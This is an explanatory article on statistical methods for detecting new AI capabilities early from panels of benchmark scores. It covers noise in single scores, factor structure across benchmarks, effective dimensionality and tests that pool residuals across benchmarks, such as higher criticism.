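# Early detection of new AI capabilities from panels of correlated benchmark scores

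## What would it mean to detect a capability before scores visibly rise?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Developers and outside evaluators run AI models on dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and other fields. The results form a *panel*, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. People mostly read the panel one column at a time, and when the scores in a column climb, they conclude that models have learned to do something new. By then, some models already have the ability. Early detection means reaching the same conclusion sooner, from score changes that are too small to stand out in any single column but would rarely occur by chance across the whole panel.

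Researchers disagree about whether new abilities arrive suddenly or only look sudden because the scoring is coarse. Either way, a score can stay flat while the underlying ability grows, because the curve that links the two can have flat stretches.

### From capability to score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write that curve as

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

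The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0%, rises through the middle and flattens again near 100%. Capability is a property of the model, while difficulty and slope are properties of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper when the tasks are closer in difficulty, because the score then rises over a narrower range of capability.

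The curve comes from item response theory, a field of educational testing, where it gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly. Rasch gave each question a difficulty in 1960, and Lord's 1980 version added the slope (*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, 2026). Ho and colleagues apply the formula to a benchmark's average score, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses it to compute the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability number for each model.

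This model is rough. Guessing sets a floor of 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, and no single number captures everything a model can do. The capability scale also has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small gain in score can reflect a large one in capability, or the reverse. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* adds that filling a benchmark with tasks of the same difficulty stretches that part of the scale.

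### Noise in a single score

Suppose a model would answer a fraction p of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and a benchmark contains n of them. The score will scatter around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for questions marked right or wrong. Some of this scatter comes from the choice of questions and some from the model itself, which may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The American standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, keeps accuracy on the fixed list of questions apart from accuracy on the wider universe of similar ones, and the uncertainty about the wider universe is larger.

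Suppose a model scores 2% on a benchmark of 100 questions and its successor scores 4%. The standard errors are 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 2.4 points, so the rise of 2 points is about 0.8 standard errors. The true success rate may have doubled, but the rise is too small to distinguish from chance, because a model whose true rate had stayed at 2% would still get four or more questions right about one time in seven.

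Miller advises evaluators to compare two models question by question, which removes the noise they share from facing the same questions. This helps little when scores are near the floor. In the most favourable case, the successor solves the two questions its predecessor solved and two more. The only evidence of improvement is then two answers that changed from wrong to right, and if the models were equally capable, two changed answers would both favour the successor one time in four.

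More questions would help, but by Miller's sample-size formula for two separate samples, detecting a rise in success rate from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 questions. A test of that size would catch the rise four times out of five and raise a false alarm one time in twenty. Benchmarks for advanced abilities are much smaller because expert questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists FrontierMath, a collection of problems by expert mathematicians, with around 300 questions, SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, with 500, and MLE-bench, built from machine-learning competitions, with 75. Differences that look larger are often within the noise too. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), an analysis of accuracy benchmarks by The Machine Learning Society found this for many published gaps between models.

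The textbook error bar is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For 2 correct answers out of 100, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and for no correct answers it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 correct answers out of 100, and from 0% to 3.7% for none. A model that solves none of 100 problems could therefore still have a true success rate of one in thirty.

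### The benchmark as a sensor

Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, compare a benchmark to a measuring instrument that works within a limited range. Below that range, all the tasks are too hard and the benchmark cannot distinguish a weak model from a very weak one, while above it, all the tasks are too easy. A designer with 1,000 questions can make them nearly equal in difficulty to measure a narrow range of ability precisely, or vary their difficulty to measure a wide range roughly.

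The formulas above put numbers on this. The table takes a benchmark of 100 questions with a slope of 1.

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score | Standard error of the score | Gain in score per unit of capability | Error in the capability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.3 points | 1.8 points | 0.75 units |
| −2 | 11.9% | 3.2 points | 10.5 points | 0.31 units |
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 points | 25 points | 0.20 units |
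| +2 | 88.1% | 3.2 points | 10.5 points | 0.31 units |
| +4 | 98.2% | 1.3 points | 1.8 points | 0.75 units |

Near the top and bottom of the score range, the error in the capability estimate grows because the gain in score per unit of capability shrinks faster than the noise does. In item response theory, a question's *information* is the square of its slope times P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses this quantity to rate how well tasks separate models. Information peaks where success and failure are equally likely, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) likewise finds that questions are most informative when their difficulty is close to the model's ability.

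The doubling from 2% to 4% corresponds to a gain of 0.71 units of capability. On another 100-question benchmark with the same slope, but with a difficulty that put the first model at 50%, the same gain would have raised the score to 67%, a rise of 2.5 standard errors.

Real benchmarks lose precision in the same way, though how much is uncertain. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, compared with about 4 points for a score of 95%. This estimate assumes equal noise at every score, but the paper warns that noise is lower near 0% and 100%. With only counting noise, the error at 95% would be closer to 1.7 points.

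Scores near a benchmark's floor can hide large differences in ability. In results published by Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o1-mini, two models from autumn 2024, scored 0% and 1% on FrontierMath but 4% and 47% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a mock version of a high-school mathematics competition. Epoch AI therefore computes a model's capability score in a single field, such as mathematics, only if the model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks.

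At the top of its scale, a benchmark is *saturated*, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines as the point where score differences no longer separate models of different capability. Rescaling the scores cannot restore those differences. In a simulation in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), the test stayed the same while the simulated examinees improved, until a quarter of them answered everything correctly. The number of distinct ability estimates in the top fifth fell from 369 to 43 under both the standard statistical model and a rival one, because any such model gives examinees with identical answers the same estimate.

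Benchmark scores can rise from near zero within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Frontier AI scored 0.26% on it at its release in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At the end of July, *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gave scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

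Not all of that rise came from new capability. ARC Prize had changed the human baseline used for scoring (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*), so the figures for March and September are not strictly comparable. OpenAI also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by enabling two settings, without changing the model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A flat score may mean that the ability is missing, that the questions are too hard to show it, or that the test setup suppresses it.

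### Alarms, false and true

A detection method needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when to raise an alarm. The rule tests a *null hypothesis*, that nothing new has appeared, against an *alternative*, that something has. For AI models, the null hypothesis has to be that they keep improving in the usual way, not that scores stay flat, because scores on the twelve benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) rise together and steeply with later release dates.

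Suppose, for simplicity, that ordinary models have a true success rate of exactly 2% on the 100-question benchmark, and that an evaluator raises an alarm at five or more correct answers. The *false alarm rate*, the chance that an ordinary model sets off the alarm, is then 5%. The *power*, the chance that the alarm detects a better model, is 37% for a new model with a true rate of 4%. Lowering the threshold to four correct answers raises the power to 57%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 14%. Without better data, an evaluator can only increase the power by accepting more false alarms, or reduce false alarms by accepting less power.

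Detection over time also involves a *detection delay*, the number of months or model releases between the change and the alarm. If every release from some date onwards had the 4% success rate, and each gave an independent chance of an alarm, the five-answer rule would take nearly three releases on average to go off. With no change, it would still go off about once in twenty releases. If the same rule were run on forty benchmarks with independent noise, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given release would be 87%.

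A detection delay means little without the false alarm rate. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and their method detected it within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. The companion article, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives only the delay and presents the method as a possible early warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which studies abilities that emerge during the training of a single model, sets a stricter standard. It measures lead time at a capped false alarm rate and includes 18 training runs in which the researchers deliberately blocked the ability. None of these runs set off an alarm, but with only 18 runs, the true false alarm rate could still be up to about 15%.

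### How benchmarks move together

Early detection has to account for the fact that the columns of a panel are far from independent. Suppose many models have scores on two programming benchmarks, A and B, and a science benchmark, C. We rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, the average squared distance from the average, is 1. The *covariance* of two rescaled columns is the average product of their values, which is positive if models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. It equals their *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1. In this example, the correlation is 0.8 for every pair.

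The three columns have a total variance of 3. The equally weighted combination of A, B and C accounts for 2.6 of this, or 87%. The two remaining directions, which contrast the benchmarks with one another, account for 0.2 each. The values 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are the *eigenvalues* of the table of covariances. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1.

A *factor* is an unobserved quantity that would explain such a pattern. If one general factor drives all three scores, and each score has a *loading* (how strongly it responds to the factor) of 0.89, then every pair has a correlation of 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.8. The *residual* is the part of a score that the factor doesn't predict. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) computes a simple kind of residual from two benchmarks. It draws the line that best predicts a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level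 science, from its score on SWE-bench Verified, and records how far above or below the line the model falls.

Real panels resemble the example. Across the 421 models in *One Capability or Many?*, almost every pair of benchmarks has a strong positive correlation. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, Epoch AI says these correlations are why a single index works at all.

### Three events with one name

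People use the term "new capability" for quite different changes in the panel's scores, and a test suited to one kind of change may miss another completely.

The general factor may start to rise faster. Scores then rise sooner than the trend predicts but in their usual proportions, so the change does not appear in the residuals. A suitable test combines each model's scores into one capability number and checks whether the slope of that number over time changes.

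A new model may do slightly better than its general ability predicts on a few benchmarks, say four out of forty, and as expected on the rest. The general factor hardly changes, and each of the four residuals is small enough to be mistaken for noise. Detecting this requires a test that combines weak evidence across benchmarks without specifying in advance which ones are affected.

In the third event, a new factor appears that some models have and others lack. Suppose half the models acquire a programming skill, unrelated to their general ability, that raises their scores on A and B by 0.9 of a standard deviation and leaves C unchanged. The eigenvalues change from 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to about 2.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The residuals on A and B now rise and fall together from model to model, so the appropriate test is one on the eigenvalues. Ho and colleagues found a mild case of such a split. Claude models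 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

The same skill can produce either a shift or a factor, depending on how many models have it. If only one model in a hundred has the programming skill, it adds about 0.008 to the variance of benchmark A, compared with 0.2 when fifty have it. An eigenvalue test therefore has almost no chance of detecting the first model with a new skill, but a test on that model's own residuals might detect it.

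## How many separate signals does a benchmark panel carry?

The example with benchmarks A, B and C had a score in every cell and a single factor behind the scores. Real panels are larger, mostly empty and less tidy. Ho and colleagues worked with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their 1,324 scores fill 19% of the 6,802 cells, even after they dropped every model with three scores or fewer. The average model has about seven scores.

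Epoch AI has since expanded the ECI panel to 59 benchmarks and now reports the index for 264 models. It runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, collects results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on scores from developers for the other 14. The panel includes older language tests such as HellaSwag and TriviaQA, along with FrontierMath, chess puzzles, and tests of computer use (OSWorld) and professional work (GDPval).

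Before fitting, Epoch AI also rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing scores zero, and stretches the scores of benchmarks with known errors. When a model has results at several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps only the best one. The best of several noisy results is higher on average than a single result, so this rule slightly favours models that evaluators have run at many settings.

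Missing scores in a panel depend on the ages of the models and benchmarks, because evaluators rarely run old benchmarks on new models, and new benchmarks did not exist when the old models came out. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and had scores for 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. Coverage was 77% for MMLU, an older knowledge test, and 21% for the newer SWE-bench Verified. In *One Capability or Many?*, only 96 of the 421 rows, each a model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

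An analyst can drop every model with a missing score, which removes most of the models, or estimate the missing scores from those of similar models. Such estimates may be good enough for describing a panel, but they are useless for early detection because they cannot show that a model did unexpectedly well.

### How strongly benchmarks agree

Epoch AI computed rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. The median across pairs of 17 benchmarks was 0.73. When Epoch AI grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones. Two benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, therefore rank models almost as similarly as two from the same category.

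Some of these pairs have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Epoch AI also warns that wide time ranges inflate the correlations. Results for METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models from December 2024 onwards, whose order can vary more from one benchmark to another.

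General progress raises the correlation between benchmarks when models of different ages are pooled. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.4 among models of the same age, and several years of general progress double the variance of each benchmark's scores, their correlation over the whole period is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. The same-age correlation of 0.4 matters more for early detection, because the null hypothesis already includes the usual progress.

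Two studies tried to remove a common cause of benchmark scores from real data. *One Capability or Many?* subtracted what a model's release date predicted for each benchmark. The first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true drop could be zero. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, subtracted the effect of model size on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size and date probably explain part of the agreement between benchmarks, but much of it remains after they are removed.

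The form of the questions may explain some of the rest. In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared 32 models on 88 benchmarks and found high correlations between nearly all the benchmarks. The correlations depended more on question format, such as multiple choice or true/false, and on which collection a benchmark came from than on the ability it was meant to measure.

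Wu and colleagues then measured overlap in a way that avoids the scores' shared format. For each benchmark, they searched ordinary text for the words whose *perplexity* (how badly a model predicts them) best predicted the models' scores, then compared these sets of words between benchmarks. The average correlation was only 0.285 for pairs of benchmarks with the same purpose and 0.087 for other pairs. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure separate abilities, because with 32 models and an enormous pool of words, many different sets would predict the same scores about equally well.

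### One factor or several?

Factor analysis splits the variance in each benchmark's scores into a part shared with the other benchmarks and a part unique to that benchmark. To decide how many factors to keep, many researchers use *parallel analysis*, which keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those usually found in random tables of the same shape as the score table.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied parallel analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own evaluations. The analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *One Capability or Many?* used the same company's data and got a similar result from 96 complete rows. The largest of the twelve eigenvalues was 9.53,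 or 79.4% of the total. The second was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57 that only one random table in twenty exceeds.

But a factor can be real and still be too weak for this test to detect. *One Capability or Many?* also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was larger than chance would explain, and it extended to most of the other benchmarks. However, it appeared only with linear methods. The plain average did better with decision-tree methods, which predicted less accurately overall.

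The best-known candidate for a second factor is "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variance. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variance. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks on which models act as agents, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights to two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

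The article offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. A new capability would raise scores across the whole panel in the deep world, but could raise them on only a few benchmarks in the contingent one. The article takes the Claudiness component as modest evidence for the contingent world, since it matches Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. The evidence is modest because the component is barely significant and the analysis filled missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models.

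Other researchers find more factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight, with labels such as long-document comprehension, domain knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and required the set to explain 85% of the variance. The first of these rules is lenient. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of pure noise, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would exceed 1 in a random table of this shape. (That figure comes from applying the law to the table's dimensions, not from the paper.)

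The better evidence for the eight factors is their stability. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared, and their directions shifted by less than 14 degrees. Kearns used the stricter parallel analysis and still kept five factors for the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, although the first explained 72% of the shared variance. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four factors.

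In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with six benchmarks. The structure they adopted has one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. When tested on held-out answers, it gave correct answers a higher predicted chance of being correct than incorrect ones 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the general factor alone. Some questions were still correlated in ways that no factor explained. Many of the models are modified copies of a few base models, so the data contain much less independent evidence than the number of models suggests.

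The number of factors thus depends on the tasks, the models and the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors. All of these panels have a dominant first factor, and most show signs of smaller ones. A panel can also miss an ability because none of its benchmarks tests it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models visual pattern puzzles like those long used in human intelligence tests. Scores on these puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, although the study covered only ten models.

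### Effective dimensionality

A single number can summarise how evenly a panel's variance spreads over different directions. If the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the *effective dimensionality* is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one direction holds all the variance, and equals the number of benchmarks if every direction holds the same amount. For benchmarks A, B and C, with eigenvalues 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it is 9 / 6.84, or 1.32. Krakauer gives a real example with 19 models and five benchmarks, where the eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 and the ratio is 1.24.

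Adding benchmarks does not necessarily raise this number much. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the formula reduces to K / (1 + (K − 1)r²). With r at Epoch AI's median of 0.73, the effective dimensionality is 1.75 for 12 benchmarks and 1.83 for 38, and it never exceeds 1.88 however many benchmarks are added. These values are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published finding, and real correlations vary from pair to pair. But they show why a panel of dozens of benchmarks can carry fewer than two signals by this measure.

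*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) computed the effective dimensionality of 22 benchmarks and suites, mostly from tables of which model passed which task. It compared each result with the value expected from random data, about TN / (T + N) for T tasks and N models. For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 134 models, random data would give 105.7, while the real data gave 7.9. The table shows this and some of the paper's other results.

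| Benchmark or suite | Tasks or scores × models | Effective dimensionality | Expected from random data | Corrected for pass/fail scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, six scores | 6 × 4,576 | 1.7 | 6.0 | about 1 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, by subtask | 43 × 188 | 4.5 | 35.0 | about 2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 46.8 | about 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 105.7 | about 4 |
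| BigCodeBench (programming) | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 134.9 | about 16 |

The six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard behave like fewer than two separate measurements. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other score.

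Sha and Zhao call their figures an upper bound because pass/fail results make tasks look more different than they are. Suppose 10% of models pass a hard task, 90% pass an easy one, and every model that passes the hard task also passes the easy one. The two tasks could measure the same ability, yet the correlation between their results is only 0.11. A benchmark with tasks of many difficulties therefore seems to have extra dimensions. For MMLU-Pro, Sha and Zhao find an effective dimensionality of 6.8 using individual questions, but only 1.1 after averaging the questions within each of its 14 subjects.

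The corrected figures in the table account for this, but they still overstate the number of usable signals. For BigCodeBench, only eight components were larger than those from randomly shuffled results. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, the first component appeared clearly in both halves, the second matched only moderately well, and the others were unstable.

Effective dimensionality is also poor at detecting new capabilities. In the example where half the models acquired a new programming skill, the eigenvalues for A, B and C changed to 2.88, 0.32 and 0.20, but the effective dimensionality rose only from 1.32 to 1.37. The formula squares the eigenvalues, so the general factor dominates the result and the second eigenvalue can grow by 60% with little effect.

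### The choice of models matters

Correlations between benchmarks can change sign from one group of models to another. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Among 188 models with public scores for each subtask, the correlation was −0.64. In that smaller group, no weighted average of the two scores with positive weights could correlate above 0.42 with both, so a single capability score would summarize the pair poorly.

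Model size explains only part of the reversal. The two groups contain different mixes of large and small models, but after Sha and Zhao adjusted for size, the correlation was still 0.32 in the full population and −0.63 in the smaller group. Selection may also contribute, since the smaller group contains a high share of well-known models. If models become well known for their overall performance, those that are weak on one benchmark must be strong on another to become well known. This selection can turn a positive correlation negative even if neither ability comes at the expense of the other.

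Scores may also vary in more ways among the strongest models, where a new capability is most likely to appear first. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall score and found an effective dimensionality of 1.6 among upper-middling models and 2.7 among the best. They suggest that leading developers train their models in more varied ways. A test that estimates correlations from all the models could therefore mistake ordinary variation among the best ones for a new capability.

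Small groups are even less reliable. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. This drop is weak evidence of a new factor, because the later figure comes from only four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a share of roughly 60%. Krakauer also treats the result as provisional.

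### What remains after subtracting the general factor

A dominant general factor can make early detection easier. If it explains 79% of a benchmark's variance, subtracting it leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 1 for the original scores. A gain of half a standard deviation in the score is then 1.1 standard deviations of the residual. The benefit is smaller among models of the same age, where the general factor explains less, and it depends on having enough scores to estimate each model's general ability.

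The subtraction also has to include the smaller existing factors. Otherwise, a new Claude model that did better on agentic tasks than its general ability predicts could set off an alarm, even if earlier Claude models had shown the same pattern.

Low dimensionality doesn't help measure the new capability itself. In a panel of twelve benchmarks, all twelve provide information about the general factor, and averaging them reduces independent noise by a factor of 3.5. If the new capability affects only two of them, averaging those two reduces the noise by a factor of 1.4. Missing scores make this worse. If a new capability affected four of the 38 benchmarks in the panel of Ho and colleagues, and scores were missing at random, about four models in ten would have no score on any of the four.

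## Can pooling reveal a shift too small to see in any one benchmark?

An analyst has one new model's scores on 40 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the analyst subtracts the score predicted from the trend among earlier models, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the noise. This gives 40 standardised residuals, z₁ to z₄₀. Under the null hypothesis, each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new capability raises some of the means above 0. For now, we assume that the noise is independent across benchmarks and that the analyst knows its size.

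The prediction has to come from earlier models. If the analyst estimated the new model's general ability from the same 40 scores, a rise on every benchmark would count as general ability, and the residuals would still average about zero. If only two benchmarks rose, about a twentieth of the rise would count as general ability.

### Four ways to combine the residuals

The *sum test* adds the residuals of all p benchmarks and rescales the total:

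Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_p) / √p.

When the residuals from p benchmarks are added, a shift common to all of them grows in proportion to p, while independent noise grows only with √p. A shift of 0.47 standard deviations on each of 40 benchmarks therefore moves Z by 0.47 × √40, or about 3. On a 100-question benchmark with a score near 50%, counting noise alone has a standard deviation of 5 points, so this shift is only 2.4 points. The average model in the panel of Ho and colleagues has only about seven scores, so it would need a shift of 1.1 standard deviations on each to reach the same Z.

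The *largest-score test* raises an alarm when the highest residual passes a threshold. Because any of the 40 benchmarks could pass it by chance, the threshold has to be higher than for a single benchmark. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, so 5% becomes 0.125% per benchmark, and the threshold rises from 1.64 to 3.02. A benchmark that shifts by 3 standard deviations passes it about half the time. The shift on that one benchmark would have to be 19 standard deviations to move the sum test's Z by 3.

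The *sum-of-squares test* uses

Q = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_p².

With 40 benchmarks and no change, Q averages 40 and exceeds 55.8 only 5% of the time. Squaring removes the sign, so losses count as much as gains.

*Higher criticism* works with p-values. The p-value of a residual is the chance of one at least that large if nothing has changed. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace the idea to a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is excited that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's score for the whole set of tests is

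√250 × (fraction significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95),

which comes to −0.43 here. A score of 2 or more would have suggested a real effect somewhere.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, replaced the fixed 5% level with a search over many levels. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, π₁ to π_p, computes

HCᵢ = √p × (i/p − πᵢ) / √(πᵢ(1 − πᵢ))

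for each i up to p/2, and takes the largest result.

Suppose the two highest of 40 residuals are both 2.7, each with a p-value of 0.0035. Neither passes the Bonferroni threshold of 3.02. One p-value that small gives a higher criticism score of only 2.3, but two give 5.0, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. *Distributions and Statistical Power of Optimal Signal-Detection Methods In Finite Cases* (Zhang, Jin and Wu, 2017) uses exact calculations to get 5% thresholds of 4.65 for 10 tests and 4.71 for 50, so the threshold for 40 benchmarks should be about 4.7.

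### When each test wins

The table compares the power of the four tests on 40 benchmarks at a false alarm rate of 5%. The figures for this example come from the formulas, not from a study. The higher criticism column is approximate, to the nearest 5 points.

| Benchmarks that shift | Shift on each, in standard deviations | Sum | Largest score | Sum of squares | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
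| 40 | 0.47 | 91% | 19% | 25% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 44% | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 24% | 27% | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 17% | 36% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 12% | 51% | 25% | 50% |

In every row, the squared shifts add up to 9, so an analyst who knew in advance which benchmarks would move could detect the change 91% of the time by adding up only those benchmarks' residuals. When four benchmarks shift and the analyst doesn't know which ones, even the best of these tests detects the change only about 30% of the time.

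The sum test is best for broad shifts, and the largest-score test is best for a shift on a single benchmark. Higher criticism has a small advantage for shifts between these extremes. The sum-of-squares test is never the most powerful in the table, but it is the only one of the four that handles mixed gains and losses well. If 20 benchmarks rose by 0.47 and the other 20 fell by 0.47, the sum test would detect the change no more often than its false alarm rate, while the sum-of-squares test would detect it 25% of the time.

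With so few benchmarks, higher criticism behaves much like the largest-score test. It raises an alarm whenever the smallest p-value is below about 0.0010, close to the Bonferroni limit of 0.00125. This condition alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found higher criticism the most powerful of several related tests when few signals are present. The related Berk–Jones test, which measures the excess of small p-values on a different scale, performed more evenly across different patterns.

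The choice of test may matter less than how weak the signal is. *A comprehensive comparison of multilocus association methods with summary statistics* reports a genetics simulation in which 5% of the variants affected a trait. With 50 variants, two tests that combine p-values had 17.1% power, compared with 15.5% for SKAT, a sum-of-squares test. With 500 variants, SKAT had slightly higher power, at 2.0% compared with 1.6%.

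An evaluator who cannot guess how many benchmarks a new capability will affect can run two tests and divide the permitted false alarms between them. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) suggest this for the sum of squares and higher criticism in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*. Running the sum and largest-score tests at a false alarm rate of 2.5% each would cover both extremes with a modest loss of power. The sum test's power in the first row of the table would fall from 91% to 85%, and the largest-score test's power in the last row would fall from 51% to 42%.

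### Pooling on real benchmarks

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used tests of this kind to detect small losses rather than gains. They compared compressed language models with the originals on up to six benchmarks totaling 25,282 questions. For each pair, they counted only the questions that exactly one version answered correctly. If compression does no harm, the original and the compressed version should be right equally often on these questions.

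The pooled test adds up the counts from all the benchmarks. In one version of Llama-3.1 8B, 1,241 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right, a net drop in accuracy of 0.79 percentage points. These counts give a pooled z of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the strongest single benchmark. Pooling strengthened the evidence of a drop even though two benchmarks showed no net change and one improved slightly.

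Another compressed version shows how pooling can hide a change. Across all six benchmarks it had 577 losses and 549 gains, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a science test, it had 17 losses and only 4 gains. The largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014, and Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, gave 0.013. The pooled test missed the drop because it weights every question equally, and MMLU-Pro, where the compressed model did slightly better, has 12,032 questions compared with GPQA's 1,192.

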